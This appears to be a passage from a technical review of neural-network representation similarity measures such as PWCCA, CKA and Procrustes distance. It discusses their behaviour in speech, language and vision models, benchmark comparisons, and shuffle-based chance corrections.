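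With 5,000 recordings, the reduction lowers the ceiling on the average chance score from about 0.55 to 0.10. But, like the truncation in SVCCA, it can remove a feature that accounts for little of a layer's variance. Mallat and colleagues found that jitter, a measure of small irregularities in pitch, was more strongly related to later layers, with scores rising from 0.52 at the start to 0.89 in the last layer. Later layers may encode jitter better, or the same information may account for more of their variance and so remain after the reduction. Repeating the analysis with more components would help distinguish these explanations.

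The figures for jitter and the other individual features are squared correlations between each feature and the layer's first canonical variable. Mallat and colleagues label them as PWCCA scores in the chart, but they are not, because the calculation does not use projection weights.

Mallat and colleagues also searched all 8,191 combinations of the thirteen layers for the best detector. The selected set of five layers had an error rate of 6.1 per cent on the evaluation data, compared with 8.1 per cent for all thirteen. Layer 11 alone did just as well, with 6.07 per cent. The link between voice quality and detection is imperfect, because the last layer had the strongest relation to voice quality but a higher error rate than layer 11.

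### Information that is present but hard to use

*What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (Pasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023) compared the layers of ten models with word identity, pronunciation, grammar and meaning. For grammar, it represented each word by a vector of how often the word belongs to each part of speech. The vector for "light", for example, is 0.52 for noun and 0.41 for adjective, with small values for proper noun and verb. Pronunciation peaked in lower layers than grammar and meaning. In the smaller models, grammar and meaning peaked in the same layers. Each word again has one fixed vector, so part of this agreement may come from word identity.

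A single frame from the centre of a word was as strongly related to word identity as the average of all the word's frames, while frames near the edges were less informative.

The researchers also tested how well each model's representations could be used to tell whether two recordings contained the same word. In the simplest version, they averaged the frames of each recording and measured the angle between the two resulting vectors. Some models did far better than others, even though their PWCCA scores against word labels were similar. The differences shrank when the researchers aligned the recordings frame by frame, and shrank further when they trained a small recurrent network to make the comparison. With the network, the average precision was 0.93 for wav2vec 2.0, 0.94 for HuBERT and 0.95 for the smaller WavLM model, where 1 is perfect.

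All these models therefore contained information about word identity, but in some it was harder to use. Unlike PWCCA against labels, the angle between two averaged vectors depends mostly on the layer's strongest patterns, so it may not reflect a word's identity if that information is weak or spread unevenly over the frames.

A high score does not show that the model uses the information either. For example, if the layer is X = (a, 0.01b) and b is the outside quantity, such as pitch, the only canonical correlation is 1, so PWCCA is also 1. But the next layer may give the second neuron a weight of zero, and then b has no effect on the output. Good performance on a downstream task also does not show that the model uses b, because the researcher trains a new readout that the original model does not have. To find out, a researcher would have to remove b from the layer and check whether the model's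 own output changes.

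## Tests, benchmarks and chance-level corrections, 2021 to 2026

Pasad checked PWCCA scores for speech models against performance on speech tasks. Other researchers have tested many similarity measures at once, using criteria that do not depend on any similarity score, such as a network's accuracy or training conditions. Ding and colleagues began this work in 2021. They require a measure to detect changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and to ignore changes that do not (specificity).

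They compared PWCCA and CKA with an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance. Each centred layer is scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1, and one layer is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. The distance is the sum of the squared differences that remain. It lies between 0 and 2 and equals 2 - 2 cos(theta), where theta is the angle between the layers in the unwhitened version of Williams and colleagues' metric.

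### Changes that alter function

To test specificity, Ding and colleagues used five pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random initial weights. Such networks make highly correlated predictions, so corresponding layers should be close. Under PWCCA, however, a network's seventh layer was further from the seventh layer of the other network than from any other layer of its own. CKA distinguished the seventh layer of the second network from the fourth or tenth layer of the first, a gap of three layers. Procrustes distance required a gap of four or five. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initial weights mainly affect unimportant directions, which the layers of one network pass on to each other, and that CCA gives these directions too much weight.

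To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, weakest first, and trained a linear classifier on the remainder to recognise the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance from the intact layer exceeded the distance between two separately trained networks. The classifier was 80 per cent accurate on the intact layer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

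| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA detected the loss first, even though the large PWCCA distances between separately trained networks raise its threshold. The order of the three measures follows from how much more weight they give to strong directions. In the layer with one neuron of length 10 and ten of length 1, all uncorrelated, deleting the ten weak neurons gives a CKA of sqrt(10,000/10,010) between the intact and reduced layers, a distance of only 0.0005. The Procrustes distance is 2 - 2 × sqrt(100/110), or 0.09. The PWCCA distance is at least 0.5, because the ten weak directions together have at least half of the projection weight.

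Ding and colleagues' sensitivity result is evidence for their version of PWCCA, with weights from the intact layer, but not for the standard 2018 code. After directions are deleted from a layer, the reduced layer spans part of the space that the intact layer spans, so every canonical correlation between them is 1. The 2018 code averages only over the directions of the narrower layer, so it would return a distance of zero after any deletion. Ding and colleagues average over all directions of the first layer, here the intact one, and the deleted directions enter with a correlation of zero.

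They then replaced the pass-or-fail tests with a quantitative one. They chose the representation with the highest accuracy in a collection as the reference. For every other representation, they recorded the distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy, then computed the rank correlation between the two. A measure does well if larger distances go with larger differences in accuracy. The mean CCA figures below are averages of the layer-by-layer results in the study's appendix.

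| What varies | Source of the accuracy figures | PWCCA | Mean CCA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and depth | Classifier for question–answer pairs | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Initial weights and depth | Sentiment classifier | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Initial weights and deleted components | Sentiment classifier | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | HANS, a test of misleading word overlap | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
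| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Test with antonyms | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Test with numbers | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Procrustes distance has the best average and is close to the best score on every test. PWCCA beats CKA and Procrustes distance on deleted components and on HANS, but comes last of the three on the other four tests. Projection weighting makes no difference on average. It helps with deleted components, where the low-variance directions disappear, and hurts with depth. These figures do not support the claim in Ding and colleagues' main text that PWCCA performs far better than the unweighted averages.

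The HANS result also weakens the objection that PWCCA is unspecific. Other researchers had fine-tuned 100 copies of one BERT model, with different random seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the HANS sentences, where the words overlap but the conclusion does not follow, ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. Distances computed on ordinary sentences partly predicted these differences. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.57 for PWCCA and 0.19 for CKA. PWCCA's lead over Procrustes distance was statistically significant in layers 8 to 12. Some of the differences between seeds that make PWCCA look unspecific therefore reflect real differences in behaviour.

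All the measures did badly on the last two tests. The benchmark also includes image classifiers, but Ding and colleagues tested only CKA and Procrustes distance on them. They could not compute PWCCA because the layers had more neurons than there were images.

### Six tests on graphs, language and images

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran six tests on 24 similarity measures, using 14 network designs and seven datasets. Two of the tests take ten networks that differ only in their random seed and correlate their similarity with differences in accuracy or in the probabilities they assign to each class.

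Three more tests use groups of five networks that share a training condition, and require a measure to rate networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. In one test the groups differ in the share of random labels, in another in how reliably an artificial "shortcut" feature gives away the correct label, and in the third in how strongly the researchers altered the training data to make the networks robust. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if the measure rates every pair from the same group as more similar than every mixed pair. The sixth test requires measured similarity to fall as two layers of the same network get further apart.

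Klabunde and colleagues give detailed results for one network of each kind: GraphSAGE for classifying the nodes of a graph, BERT for film reviews, and ResNet18 for classifying images. Each cell below gives the scores for PWCCA, linear CKA and the best of all 24 measures, in that order. Higher scores are always better.

| Test | GraphSAGE | BERT | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy differences | -0.05 / 0.27 / 0.42 | -0.33 / -0.06 / 0.35 | -0.02 / 0.36 / 0.36 |
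| Output differences | 0.38 / 0.58 / 0.63 | -0.32 / 0.48 / 0.56 | 0.13 / 0.30 / 0.45 |
| Random labels | 0.44 / 0.66 / 0.92 | 0.27 / 0.59 / 0.99 | 0.81 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.43 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.38 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Altered training data | 0.57 / 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.98 |
| Order of layers | 1.00 / 0.89 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.11 / 0.87 / 0.97 |

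CKA outperformed PWCCA in 15 of the 18 cells. On BERT, PWCCA ranked first of the 24 measures at ordering layers but last at reflecting differences in output, where its correlation had the wrong sign.

The small number of inputs probably explains much of the BERT result. The validation set of film reviews has 872 sentences, and a BERT layer has 768 neurons. Two layers that each span 768 dimensions must share at least 768 + 768 - 871 = 665 of them, so at least that many of the 768 canonical correlations are exactly 1, regardless of what the networks have learned. At most 103 can distinguish one pair of networks from another. The method can still order layers correctly, since that requires only small differences in the right direction.

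Chance similarity is less likely to explain the results for the graph network, where the inputs were 10,000 nodes and PWCCA still trailed on every test except layer order. ResNet18's low score on layer order may have the same cause as the failure in the 2019 layer-matching test, because its layers differ in width.

No measure was consistently best. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of nearest neighbours of each input, did best on images, and neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. As a group, the two CCA-based measures, PWCCA and SVCCA, generally did worse than measures that align the layers, compare similarities between inputs or compare neighbours. Klabunde and colleagues add that preprocessing matters. Two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the layers are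 first scaled to the same overall size scored 0.49 and 0.86 on BERT with random labels.

The five tests other than layer order use only the last hidden layer, so they provide little evidence about comparisons of earlier layers. They also assume that different training produces different representations in that layer, which researchers cannot fully control. Two networks may behave identically but compute their outputs differently.

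### Families of vision models

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* uses the design of networks as its criterion. It covers 35 image models in six families: convolutional networks and Transformers, each trained with or without labels, and two hybrid designs. All of them had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so differences in training data cannot separate the families. The comparison uses the second-to-last layer and 50,000 images. The score for each measure is

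d' = (mean similarity within families - mean similarity between families) / sqrt(average of the two variances)

| Measure | d' |
|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching of single neurons | 3.59 |
| Procrustes alignment | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

RSA correlates the distances between inputs in one layer with those in the other. Measures that fit one layer to another separate the families less well as the permitted map becomes more flexible, from matching neurons to rotating the layer to any linear map. PWCCA's low score fits this pattern but is not necessarily a defect. A measure of linearly available information should not separate the families well if they all make much the same information available to a linear readout and differ mainly in how strongly they represent it. The study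 does not determine whether this explains the low score or the methods are at fault.

The study labels its measure PWCCA but uses the same formula as Gröger and colleagues, which gives nearly equal weights. The 1.55 is therefore closer to a result for mean CCA than for PWCCA as Morcos and colleagues defined it in 2018. Nobody has run this comparison with the 2018 weights.

The study then combines the measures by turning each table of similarities into a network of links between models and repeatedly strengthening links that several measures support. The combined score separates the families with a d' of 12.42, while simply averaging the measures brings no such gain. Some of the increase may come from the procedure itself, since repeated averaging over near neighbours tightens clusters. PWCCA was one of the seven measures combined, but the results do not show what it contributed.

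For brain data, the study tested whether a measure gave higher similarity scores to scans of the same visual region in different people than to scans of different regions. The four people scanned had all viewed the same 1,000 images. The study left out PWCCA and SVCCA because the recordings had far more measurement points than there were images, which inflated both scores.

### How far chance moves the score

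*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* measured this inflation for PWCCA using pairs of independent random layers. It varied the number of inputs for layers of 500 neurons and, separately, varied the layer width with 1,000 inputs. The scores of PWCCA, SVCCA and CKA covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so some unrelated layers looked almost perfectly aligned. For 500 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the chance-level formula for Gaussian noise gives 0.64.

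The alternative proposed in the study is a triplet index, which uses only the order of distances. It is the share of cases in which both layers agree on whether input A is closer to B or to C. Unrelated layers agree half of the time, so the index's chance level is 0.5 for any layer width and any number of inputs.

A second experiment moved 2 per cent of the inputs far away in one of two otherwise identical layers. CKA and two neighbour-based measures fell almost to zero, while PWCCA and SVCCA fell noticeably but less. In the artificial version of the test, with 50 neurons and 20 moved inputs, at least 30 canonical correlations remain exactly 1, so mean CCA cannot fall below 0.6. As with a single moved input, PWCCA is similarly protected only if its weights come from the undisturbed layer. The triplet index stayed at about 0.94 or above, because 94 per cent of triplets contain none of the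 moved inputs.

### Correcting a score against shuffled data

Instead of replacing the measures, Gröger and colleagues correct them. Their method works for any score with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score s for the two layers as they are.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input's activations in X now face those of a random other input in Y, and compute the score again. Shuffling keeps everything about each layer except the pairing.
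3. Repeat this K times. Gröger and colleagues use 200 to 500 shuffles.
4. Sort the K shuffled scores together with the real one and take the value 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold t. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
5. Set the corrected score to (s - t) / (1 - t), or to zero if s is below t.

A perfect score remains 1, and a score that shuffled data could easily produce becomes 0. If the layers are unrelated, the real pairing is another random pairing, and its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list. The corrected score is then above zero in at most 5 per cent of cases, regardless of the layers' widths or the distribution of their activations.

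The two MNIST networks in the tutorial had a PWCCA of 0.715 with a chance level of 0.192. With so many inputs, shuffled scores vary little, so the threshold would be close to 0.192 and the corrected score about 0.65. The same raw score from layers with only two inputs per neuron, where the chance level is 0.64, would be corrected to about 0.2.

The correction cannot restore information that the raw score lacks. If a layer is wide enough to span the whole space of centred vectors, every canonical correlation is 1 for both the real pairing and every shuffled one. The threshold is then also 1, and the correction formula divides zero by zero. In simulations with unrelated layers, Gröger and colleagues found that PWCCA rises towards its maximum once the width reaches the number of inputs, n. Mean CCA peaks at that width and then falls, but only because the sum of n - 1 perfect correlations is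 divided by a growing number of neurons, so the fall does not make it more trustworthy. The study's PWCCA formula gives the surplus directions no weight because they have zero length. Its weights are otherwise nearly equal, which matters less here than in the comparison of model families because projection weighting does not change the chance level.

Shuffling also assumes that the rows are interchangeable. Neighbouring frames of a speech recording are not, so a user would have to shuffle whole recordings or blocks of frames. Shuffling takes more computation with PWCCA than with CKA, because PWCCA needs a new matrix decomposition for each shuffle, while CKA can reuse the similarities between inputs.

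A corrected score above zero does not show that two networks have learned the same thing. Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks, and corrected CKA stayed at zero. But if the networks were invertible linear maps, each layer would be a linear transformation of the other, and PWCCA would be 1 before and after correction, given enough inputs. Comparisons therefore still need an untrained network as a baseline.

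### Whether models converge

Researchers have so far applied the correction mainly to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even between models of text and models of images. Gröger and colleagues repeated the supporting experiment with 12 language models, 17 image models and 1,024 captioned images.

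The original analysis compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reports the highest score, which also inflates the result. Two models with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs, and the highest of 288 chance scores is larger than a typical one. Deeper models therefore look more similar even if they are unrelated. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers of the second model, recompute the scores for all pairs and keep the highest. They repeat this to get a distribution of highest chance scores and use it to set the threshold. Correcting each pair separately and then picking the highest does not remove the inflation.

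For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores with the ranking of the language models by capability:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, estimator without sampling bias | 0.65 | -0.01 |
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (10 per input) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

SVCCA also lost its upward trend in a smaller test with one family of image models. Every pair of models was still more similar than chance by both CKA and shared neighbours, but the apparent evidence of growing similarity from CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance largely disappeared. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement of the inputs.

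They publish no corresponding result for PWCCA, which could not have produced one when applied to whole layers. The language models have between 1,024 and 8,192 neurons per layer, enough to span the whole space of centred vectors over 1,024 inputs. If the neurons do span that space, PWCCA is 1 for every pair of models and every shuffle. SVCCA avoids this problem by first reducing the number of dimensions. The finding is therefore evidence about SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes distance, and PWCCA provides no evidence for or against it.

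In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) accept the correction but dispute the conclusion. They argue that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, because shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA covers the whole dataset and depends on exact distances. They added a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores exact distances. It links all the inputs of a layer into the tree with the shortest total length and counts the links two models share.

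After the same correction, this global measure also rose with capability. Across the 204 pairs of models, its rank correlation with shared neighbours was 0.97. You and colleagues then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the two models. As they increased this penalty, both the local and global scores fell and the trend with capability flattened. On their account, models converge on which inputs belong together, near and far, and much less on how far apart the inputs are. They discuss PWCCA as a measure that depends on numerical relations but do not test it.
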